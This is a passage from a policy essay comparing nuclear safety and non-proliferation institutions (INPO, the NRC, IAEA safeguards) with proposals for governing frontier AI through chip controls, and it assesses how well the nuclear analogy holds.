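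1. **Inspection.** Every two years, a team of about 20 people inspects each site. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that inspection only. They study the plant's data for two weeks, then spend two weeks on site, where they watch operators deal with simulated emergencies and look at training, maintenance and safety culture. They don't use a checklist, because INPO doesn't want plants to aim for ticked boxes.
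2. **Grading.** INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1 and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.
3. **The chief executives' meeting.** At an annual conference, INPO's president takes the chief executives into a private room and tells them every site's grade. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.
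4. **Follow-up.** The plant states what it will do about each problem. INPO watches weak plants more closely and can arrange for other companies to lend them staff.

The private meeting relies on executives' pride and fear of embarrassment, which are more dependable than their concern for the public. In 2010, Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told reporters that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units, according to Claims Journal. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he said.

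Insurance adds financial pressure. The companies insure their plants against damage through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges lower premiums for plants with good INPO grades. Its staff can view the grades at INPO's office. The insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO or prove that they have equivalent oversight, and its board would probably consider cancelling the cover of a company that left INPO.

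The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects plants itself and can order them to close. INPO meets NRC officials four times a year and tells them if it finds serious problems at a plant. Otherwise, only the chief executives and site managers learn what INPO finds. This secrecy probably makes people franker, but it also means the public has to trust companies to judge one another fairly. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has asked whether an inspector funded by the industry can be impartial.

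### Peach Bottom

INPO made its reputation at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to the company's board, and Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and raises concerns about supervision and "culture" with the chief executive |
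| December 1985 | INPO inspects early and gives the plant a 5 |
| October 1986 | INPO inspects early again, finds some improvement and gives it a 4 |
| March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down after reports of operators sleeping on shift |
| September 1987 | INPO gives it another 5 |

The company's own investigation had found worse problems than its managers disclosed. Staff described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and at least one occasion when everyone there was asleep. In October 1987, seven months after the shutdown, the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

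The oil spill commission credits INPO with a large part in what happened at Peach Bottom and says INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's shutdown order. Pate, however, attributed the order to the reports of sleeping operators, and by his chronology INPO had already been warning the company for more than two years without much effect. The commission also says a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for over a year after it first received that grade. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency closed the plant because it no longer had reasonable assurance of safe operation.

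INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. A panel of industry executives it had convened condemned the company's recovery plan, several top managers lost their jobs in 1988, and other companies took notice. INPO's inspectors had recognised early that the plant was dangerous, which supports judging safety culture in advance, but peer pressure didn't move a chief executive who was determined to ignore it.

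### Did it make reactors safer?

American reactors performed better after 1979. James Ellis, INPO's chief executive, told the oil spill commission in 2010 that a typical reactor had produced about 63 per cent of its maximum output in the 1980s and now produced about 91 per cent. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, automatic shutdowns had fallen over the same period from about seven a year at each reactor to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure to a sixth of its earlier level. Fewer automatic shutdowns are good evidence about safety, because each one means something went wrong and the plant had to rely on its protective systems.

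The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it sounds. American reactors have operated for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Suppose the true risk were one meltdown every 1,500 reactor-years, or about one every 16 years with some 95 reactors running. We would then expect three meltdowns over that period, and the chance of seeing none would be about *e*⁻³, or 5 per cent. The clean record therefore makes a much higher risk unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the risk is as low as the public would want.

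INPO's supporters also cite research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an E&E News article, mentions a 1998 study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This appears to be Humera Khan's master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (1998). Khan built a computer simulation of how information moves through the industry, then connected it to an existing model of a single nuclear company to see how much the company would learn from INPO.

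Such a simulation can show how sharing lessons might improve a plant and, if its assumptions are right, roughly by how much. But the modeller has to decide how plants learn, so the simulation is not independent evidence that INPO caused the improvement.

INPO's effect is very hard to separate from everything else that changed. Every American nuclear operator belongs to it, so researchers have no similar plants outside it for comparison. The NRC wrote many new rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Later, states opened their electricity markets to competition and large companies bought small companies' reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these two changes were associated with a 10 per cent rise in reactors' operating performance, mostly from fewer and shorter outages, so that part of the improvement can't be credited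 to INPO alone.

A plant can also produce a lot of power while becoming unsafe. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten through the reactor vessel's lid until only about three-eighths of an inch of metal was holding back the coolant. The corrosion had been growing for years while the plant generated electricity, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it. Science 2.0's *Fukushima Report Questions US Nuclear Safety Culture* reports that experts on a National Academy of Sciences committee later disagreed about how much the case revealed. Some thought it showed weak oversight, because the NRC had let the plant run despite strong signs that it was breaking the rules. Others pointed out that the NRC had afterwards closed and fined the plant, and that the incident was over ten years old.

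Rees was convinced that INPO had transformed the industry. His interviews are good evidence of how executives came to see one another, and they support the idea that peer pressure changed what companies did, but they don't show how many accidents it prevented. It is reasonable to conclude that INPO helped, probably quite a lot in its first decade, but how much of the improvement it caused is unknown.

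### Peer pressure with a regulator behind it

Peach Bottom suggests that INPO may have worked only because the NRC could close plants or write stricter rules if the industry failed to correct itself. Companies also listened to INPO because they didn't want to look bad in front of their peers, but without the threat of NRC action, a stubborn company could have put up with the embarrassment.

Two examples from other industries support the same conclusion. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had underestimated the danger of falling house prices. Chemical companies set up the Responsible Care scheme after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India. In a 2000 study of American chemical firms, Andrew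 King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. At the time the scheme had no serious penalties for members who did nothing. The oil spill commission, by contrast, thought that peer pressure among executives had made the scheme a success.

INPO's defenders can reply that the regulator needed INPO too. The NRC had been regulating reactors for four years when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and its inspectors mainly checked whether plants met minimum rules. INPO could assess whether a plant was well run. It could also match the industry's salaries, so it could hire inspectors who knew at least as much as the people they were inspecting. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". According to Ellis, in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut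 down a plant or delay starting one until they had fixed a safety problem.

That reply shows that INPO added something, but it doesn't show that INPO could have managed without the NRC, because it has never had to. The oil spill commission sensibly concluded that an industry's own policing can supplement government regulation but cannot replace it.

INPO also had unusual advantages. In slides for a Stanford audience, Ellis listed several: a single accident that transformed the industry, companies that mostly served their own regions and so competed less, nearly identical technology, and no trade secrets to protect. Anyone who proposes an INPO for frontier AI companies, which compete fiercely and guard their methods, must explain what would replace these conditions.

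### Whether vigilance lasts

Weinberg asked for longevity as well as vigilance, and longevity may be harder to achieve. After a long period without accidents, precautions look like a waste of money even when they are the reason there were none, and the people who remember the last accident retire.

Regulators can also have a poor safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) accepts that the NRC had restored a good safety culture at several troubled plants, but argues that conditions inside the agency were at least as bad as they had been at those plants. It says NRC managers dismissed signs that their own staff were afraid to raise problems. The group is a long-standing critic of the NRC, so its judgement is not neutral, but it held the agency to the same standard the agency applied to the plants.

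*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, argues that AI companies' demand for electricity is now weakening nuclear regulation. These companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop, so nuclear power can't meet that timetable unless licensing and construction become far faster.

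Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf object especially to a May 2025 executive order directing the NRC to reform itself. They argue that the order makes the regulator less independent. It also casts doubt on two long-standing principles of radiation protection: the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, and the rule that operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Guerra and Khlaaf think officials are abandoning these principles without a well-tested replacement. They add that AI companies that invest in the firms supplying their power may have a conflict of interest over safety.

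Their evidence that regulation is under pressure is stronger than their evidence that AI is the main cause. Reactor developers had complained about slow and costly licensing for decades, and some radiation scientists doubted the linear model long before AI data centres existed. In 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to direct the NRC to license reactors more efficiently. AI has made the demand for speed more urgent and given it richer supporters. It has also given governments a national security argument that regulators find hard to resist.

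INPO's position became less secure in 2026. The US Department of Energy was running a pilot programme for new reactor designs, and President Trump had set a target of starting chain reactions by 4 July. Only one of the nine companies in the pilot, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho. Oklo, whose backers include OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy made no commitment but didn't rule it out. The other four either gave no answer on membership or didn't reply.

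Some of this hesitation is reasonable. INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors, and many of the new companies have only designs on paper, so inspectors have nothing to visit. INPO said it had 11 suppliers in the programme and was in contact with 12 more companies, and that together these made up most of the leading new developers. Insurers may also push the rest to join when those companies need cover. But the start-ups did not experience the Three Mile Island accident, and Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said newcomers are more likely to regard INPO as red tape because they haven't seen it make plants more reliable.

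The more serious problem is that each layer of oversight is now relying on another. Nieh has defended plans to cut the NRC's inspections of power plants by saying that the industry's own safety culture is extremely strong. Meanwhile Aalo, a new company, said it was too early to commit to the framework of INPO, the industry's safety institution, because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

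People who trust institutions can point out that none of this is permanent. Companies can still join INPO, and a later government can restore the NRC's inspections and independence. But it took accidents to get people to build safeguards that might have prevented them. Operators founded INPO only after Three Mile Island, and the IAEA's advisers started writing about safety culture only after Chernobyl.

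## The view that control of materials and equipment decides the outcome

Five years before he called for vigilant and long-lived institutions, Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that social problems are hard because a great many people have to be persuaded to behave differently. A technical project takes far fewer decisions. In his example, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. Weinberg hoped that engineers could find more "technological fixes", which remove or ease a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes. He had coined the term the year before, according to Johnston (2018) in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*.

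One of his examples was contraception. The pill works only if a woman is motivated to take it every day, whereas an intrauterine device requires only one decision. He also liked Ralph Nader's remark that safer cars would probably reduce deaths faster than a campaign to teach careful driving.

Controlling the material for a bomb is attractive because no government can build one without fissile material, and inspectors can weigh plutonium. Nobody can measure a government's ambitions, and an election or a coup can change them overnight. On this view, outsiders should concentrate on enrichment plants and on reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, and they don't need to persuade every government to stop wanting the bomb. The same controls work against terrorists, even though nobody expects their values to improve.

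Weinberg's own plans show how a technological fix can create a new problem. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), he recalled seeing nuclear energy as the "ultimate" technological fix, one that would end quarrels over scarce raw materials. In 1966 he suggested spending about $4 billion a year on huge nuclear desalination plants along the dry coasts of troubled regions. He wanted to power them with breeder reactors, which make more fissile material than they use. The plan would have eased disputes over water, but it would also have put large amounts of plutonium in places where governments had strong reasons to want a bomb.

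He accepted much of this criticism in general terms. He wrote that technical solutions tend to replace one social problem with another, and that technology "will never replace social engineering" but can buy time.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

Nuclear safeguards start from an estimate that the IAEA calls a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The estimate allows for losses in manufacturing, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction.

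The IAEA's safeguards glossary also gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. These times determine how quickly inspectors need to notice a loss. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) lists the standard goals for detection time, which the IAEA can relax for states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

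| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

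Accounting is fairly easy at an ordinary power reactor, because the fuel arrives and leaves in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count one by one. If an assembly is missing, something is wrong. A plant that dissolves fuel or handles powder is much harder to check, since some material sticks to the equipment and no instrument is exact. There, inspectors calculate a balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

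Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, takes in 7,500 and ships out 7,400. It should have 600 left. If the operator measures only 580, 20 kilograms are unaccounted for, which is enough for two bombs. The difference might be due to theft or measurement error.

Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant shows how large the error can be. Its designers planned for 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, repeats a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who assumed a measurement error of 1 per cent. The steps are as follows:

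1. The result implies that about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium pass through the plant in a year. One per cent of that is 75 kilograms, which is the standard error of the balance.
2. Inspectors don't want to accuse an honest operator more than 5 per cent of the time. They therefore raise an alarm only if the shortfall is above 1.645 standard errors, or about 123 kilograms.
3. For a theft to set off the alarm 95 per cent of the time, it has to be twice that size, about 246 kilograms. That is more than 30 significant quantities.

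If someone stole 8 kilograms over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. Japan's utilities expect Rokkasho to separate only 6.6 tonnes a year, according to SRS Watch (2023), an American campaign group. At that output, with the same percentage error, the smallest theft that inspectors could reliably detect would still be about 217 kilograms.

More frequent balances make a sudden theft easier to notice, but a patient thief could still take 150 grams a week unnoticed. Engineers already knew about these problems. According to PNNL, an American national laboratory, the large Barnwell reprocessing plant had challenged inspectors' ability to meet the IAEA's goals by the late 1970s.

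Nuclear plants have lost track of plutonium for long periods. By 1994 a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan had 69 kilograms unaccounted for. Most of it had stuck to the inside of the equipment, and the operator spent $100 million and more than two years reducing the discrepancy to under 10 kilograms. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium for eight months before anyone noticed. Lyman rightly cites the leak as proof that the accounts were far too slow. But safeguards staff were the first to notice it, at a time when several safety instruments were not working.

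However, Lyman's calculation covers only the accounts. The Japanese government has pointed out that seals and surveillance also protect the material, as CNIC's *Data*, a note by a Japanese anti-nuclear group, acknowledges. A thief would have to get the plutonium past cameras and guards as well as hide the loss in the accounts. This makes a successful theft much less likely than the figures above suggest, though nobody can say by how much. The IAEA describes the deterrent effect of safeguards as essentially impossible to quantify.

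Secret plants are a bigger problem than imprecise accounting, because inspectors can't account for material they don't know about. During the 1990s the IAEA discovered undeclared nuclear work in states that had promised to declare everything. It responded with the Additional Protocol, adopted in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access. Coverage is still uneven. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, but those in India, Israel and Pakistan covered only specified items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. According to figures from a few years earlier in Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries. In another 105, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material.

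### Why only nine states have the bomb

In March 1963 there were four nuclear powers. Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970, and that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Today nine countries have them. South Africa also built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

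President Kennedy's forecast does not show that controls prevented the other six to sixteen nuclear-armed states. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had good reason to mention a frightening number, and he was describing what might happen if the negotiations failed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed that August to a partial ban, which still allowed underground tests.

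Researchers who emphasise supply study what helps a state get the bomb. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) collected data on what he calls sensitive transfers, meaning help with bomb design, supplies of weapon-usable material, and help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants. His statistical analysis found that states receiving these transfers were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, as were states with more industrial capacity. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2010) gives the example of Israel, which received sensitive help from France between 1959 and 1965 and is thought to have built its first weapon by 1967.

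Matthew Fuhrmann found a much broader danger in civilian nuclear cooperation. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) describes his data on more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. A companion article, *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009), concludes that even apparently innocent help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, makes a state more likely to seek the bomb and eventually to get it.

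These findings have different implications for policy. If Matthew Kroenig is right that sensitive transfers are what count, suppliers can refuse to sell two or three kinds of plant and keep trading in everything else. If Fuhrmann is right, they also have to worry about what students learn, because inspectors cannot take that knowledge back.

Both sets of results have the same two weaknesses. Only about ten states have ever built a bomb, so a few cases can change the statistics, and governments that already want one are more likely to seek help. The political scientist Nicholas Miller disputes the broader claim in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, a 2017 article. He compared countries with and without nuclear power programmes and found that those with programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argues that a power programme gives a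 state useful skills but also draws the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and makes the state dependent on suppliers who can cut it off.

Even supply depends partly on motives, because somebody has to decide to sell. According to Kroenig, governments provide sensitive nuclear help mainly when it will constrain an enemy, and hold back when a new nuclear power would threaten them. Few suppliers sold simply because they were desperate for money.

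Other researchers start with the demand for weapons, since dozens of countries could have built a bomb and most never seriously tried. In a 1996 article, Scott Sagan checked three explanations against the histories of several nuclear programmes: states build bombs for security, because powerful groups at home want them, or because of what the weapons symbolise. He found that security, the usual explanation, was not enough. India first exploded a device ten years after China's first test, a long delay for a government responding to an urgent threat. Sagan thought the prime minister's political troubles explained the timing better.

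Etel Solingen's 2007 book *Nuclear Logics* compares nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East, many of which faced serious threats. She found that leaders who relied on trade and foreign investment to stay in power tended to avoid nuclear weapons, because the sanctions and suspicion provoked by a weapons program would have ruined their economic plans. Leaders who relied on self-sufficiency and hostility to foreigners had less to lose from such a program.

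For *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans measured how leaders of France, Australia, Argentina and India described their nations in speeches, then compared the results with historical records of their nuclear decisions. The leaders who most wanted the bomb were "oppositional nationalists", his term for leaders who intensely fear a foreign enemy and believe their nation is at least its equal. Few heads of government fit that description, which Hymans thinks is the main reason so few states have nuclear weapons. His method avoids inferring leaders' beliefs from the decisions those beliefs are supposed to explain, but four countries is a small sample.

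These studies support only a narrow form of the view that values matter. Hymans's evidence is about the convictions of a handful of leaders, and Solingen's is mostly about their interests. Neither found that the moral views of ordinary citizens decided whether a country built the bomb.

Motives also can't explain why some governments wanted a bomb for years and never got one. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans reported that all seven states that began dedicated weapons programmes before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, after about 17 years on average. He used case studies, including Iraq and China, to argue that bad management was the main cause of the delays and failures. Many of the later programmes were run by rulers who treated the state as personal property. These rulers interfered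 with their scientists, set them against one another and destroyed the professional pride that difficult technical work depends on.

Tighter controls on supply would explain the dates equally well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the main suppliers began coordinating their export rules after India's nuclear test in 1974. Programmes that started later had worse managers, but they also had more trouble buying equipment. Comparing individual countries is a better way to separate the two effects.

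### Japan and Iraq

Japan could have built a nuclear bomb decades ago. At the end of 2024 it had about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium in the country, more than 1,000 significant quantities, and roughly four times that amount in Britain and France. It also has advanced industry and its own space rockets. A secret government study in the late 1960s concluded that Japan could make a small number of plutonium weapons, but that doing so would do the country too much political and diplomatic harm.

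Lack of material doesn't explain Japan's decision not to build nuclear weapons. The United States had promised to defend it, its economy depended on trade and imported fuel, and many of its people abhorred nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Solingen emphasises that its post-war leaders staked their careers on economic growth. Interests and values favoured the same choice, so the case can't show which mattered more.

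Safeguards help explain why other countries tolerate Japan's stockpile. Discussions with the IAEA about how to inspect Rokkasho began in 1988, well before construction, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority says the IAEA and Japan have jointly run a laboratory at the site since 2005. If a future Japanese government wanted a bomb, it would probably have to expel the inspectors first, and its neighbours would know. Without that assurance, South Korea might have found it harder to forgo a bomb of its own.

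Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb and had plenty of oil money, but Iraq struggled to get the equipment to make one. After Israel bombed the French-built Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Modern centrifuges were hard to buy, so its scientists spent years on electromagnetic separation, a slow and wasteful method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the declared buildings at Iraq's main nuclear site and reported nothing wrong, while secret work went on in other buildings nearby. In 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq ordered a crash effort to make a bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its research reactors. Iraq still had no bomb after roughly a decade of work when the Gulf War stopped the effort.

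Hymans blames Saddam's management. The regime jailed two of its leading nuclear scientists, Jafar Dhia Jafar and Hussain al-Shahristani. Jafar agreed to lead the enrichment work, but al-Shahristani refused to work on a weapon and spent more than ten years in prison. Frightened managers also promised results they couldn't deliver.

The bombing of Osirak is harder to assess. It denied Iraq one possible source of plutonium, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that it also made Iraq, which had been hesitant, determined to pursue nuclear weapons.

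If another state had given Iraq 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 1985, even a badly run programme might well have made a crude bomb within a few years. Better managers would have sped up the programme, but Iraq would still have had to produce the uranium. Scarcity of material was therefore probably the most important restraint on Iraq, and bad management made it last longer. Japan would probably not have built a bomb even without safeguards, at least while American protection lasted. Controls on materials had the most effect where leaders badly wanted the weapon, but did much less to keep the number of such leaders small.

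### Chips as the thing to count

People who apply this lesson to AI usually propose controlling compute. Hatz describes one version, called "Chips for Peace" after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Participating countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and together deny chips to countries that did not join. Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, partly because a few companies dominate the chip industry.

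One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). TSMC relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. A few governments could therefore monitor nearly all the new supply of these chips, as the nuclear suppliers do with enrichment equipment.

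Nobody has agreed on a significant quantity for chips, but one can be estimated. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, reaching the threshold would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or around 29,000 chips running for 100 days. They would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as a town, so an operator would struggle to hide them all in one place.

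Governments could track such a stock in several ways. Manufacturers know how many chips they make and who buys them. Satellite images and electricity companies' records can reveal large data centres. A chip could also help to prove its location if it held a secret key that its owner couldn't copy. A trusted server would send the chip a message and time the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two thousandths of a second would show that the chip was less than 300 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. Nvidia has developed optional software for locating chips but opposes any built-in means of switching them off.

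A chip's location is much less informative than an IAEA measurement. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent has very few civilian uses, so finding it is suspicious. But the same chips can train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Hatz also notes that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. She cites a more hopeful view from Mauricio Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear arms agreements. He thinks governments could reduce the difficulties to a level they have handled before if they focus on hardware and develop verification methods early.

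Existing export controls are much cruder than these proposals. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. It has no equivalent of IAEA inspectors to check what buyers do with the chips, and the controls place no limits on American companies at home. Their main aim is to preserve an American lead. Hatz warns that controls run by a group of advanced countries can deepen inequality between states. Critics have long made the same complaint about the nuclear rules.

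American policy on chip exports has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. In May it dropped a rule, issued by President Biden in his last days in office, that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. By August it had agreed to allow H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case. A chip shortage in China therefore depends partly on what American officials want at the time. Kroenig found that nuclear exports similarly depended on what supplier governments wanted, though their motives were more often strategic than commercial.

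### How much time chip controls can buy

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. By the calculation above, 140,000 chips is nearly five significant quantities. The comparison overstates the danger a little, because smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, while a large training run needs chips connected in one place. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres without importing any.

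Controls also encourage substitutes. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can obtain. It doubts that chips meet this condition, since a few countries' dominance of the industry is temporary and China has strong reasons to catch up. On this argument, export controls give the country that imposes them a limited period of advantage, and the result depends on how it uses that period.

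The compute that a dangerous model requires can also fall. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in 2040 as it is today. But if better training methods halved the compute needed each year, the number of chips in the example would fall from 29,000 to about 7,000 after two years and fewer than 1,000 after five. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early sign of this at the end of 2024, when it reported training its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. That figure left out earlier experiments, so it understates what the company needed.

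Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, weaken the controls further. Anyone who downloads one can skip the training run, the step that needs tens of thousands of chips. AI Frontiers argues that states will have much less reason to stockpile controlled chips if open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes.

How good open-weight models are depends on how far they trail the closed models that companies keep to themselves. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The second estimate also roughly compares open and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed.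 The estimates differ partly because the shorter one counts open models from every country. Both rely on standard tests, which developers can train for, so the gap in practical work may be wider.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card could match the best systems of 6 to 12 months earlier, at least on the tests it used. Inspectors could not keep track of every computer with such a card.

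Supporters of chip controls can reply that the controls caused part of the lag. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The lag could also grow if the companies with the best open models stopped publishing them, as some may do when the models become more valuable or more dangerous. The controls' effectiveness would then also depend on those companies' motives.

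A short delay can still be useful, as Weinberg thought. Seven months would give software companies time to repair many of the security flaws that a new model can find. But it isn't long for building institutions. America's reactor operators needed nine months just to found INPO, even under pressure from the Three Mile Island accident.

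## The view that AI is too unlike nuclear technology

If chip controls can gain only months, nuclear history may be a poor guide to AI. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) is an early statement of this view. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz made a fuller case in a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, calling an AI policy built around the nuclear analogy "conceptually flawed". Two more critiques followed in September 2026, an essay by Gibbons for War on the Rocks and another in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval republished in Russian.

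The critics list many of the same differences between AI and nuclear technology. But a difference matters to the argument only if it removes whatever produced the nuclear result, and most of these differences undermine one nuclear lesson without affecting others.

### Software can be copied

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium leave traces that inspectors can measure, but model weights don't. Afina and Lewis point out that even tiny traces of nuclear material can expose secret work. In 2003, for example, IAEA swabs in Iran picked up particles of highly enriched uranium that the country's declarations didn't explain.

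Accounting doesn't work for model weights either. If a thief takes eight kilograms of plutonium, the store is eight kilograms short, and inspectors have at least a chance of noticing. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the opening and closing stocks match and the "material unaccounted for" is zero. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that users can cheaply remove the guardrails of an openly released model by training it further on dangerous data.

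People could copy one part of nuclear technology, the design of the bomb. Soviet spies obtained American plans in 1945, and the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan later sold Libya a warhead design. The design was of little use because Libya was still a long way from having any fissile material when it gave up its programme in 2003. A stolen AI model is much closer to a finished product, because the thief can rent the chips to run it.

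Copying therefore seriously weakens the lesson about controlling materials, but the lesson still partly holds because training a new frontier model takes a great many chips. Klyman and Piliero themselves count this reliance on physical inputs as a "fortunate similarity" between the two technologies.

The objection is weaker against the lessons from reactor safety. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depended on knowing who ran every reactor in the United States, not on uranium being scarce. Governments can likewise know who runs every frontier model as long as the companies keep the weights to themselves.

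### Uses throughout the economy

Kahn and Horowitz note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and that weapons are the use of nuclear technology that matters most in international politics. AI has uses in almost every industry, so a government that denies a rival the chips for military AI also denies them to the rival's hospitals.

According to Klyman and Piliero, nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use. A country can run an ordinary power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. AI systems have no such line, because a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

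Some people who hold this view make the line between peaceful and military nuclear technology sound sharper than it was. They say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, but France has done it commercially for decades, and Japan built the Rokkasho plant to supply fuel for its power reactors. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where the line is. She says governments drew it through long political, legal and technical negotiations, and chose rules that states would accept over the rules hardest to cheat.

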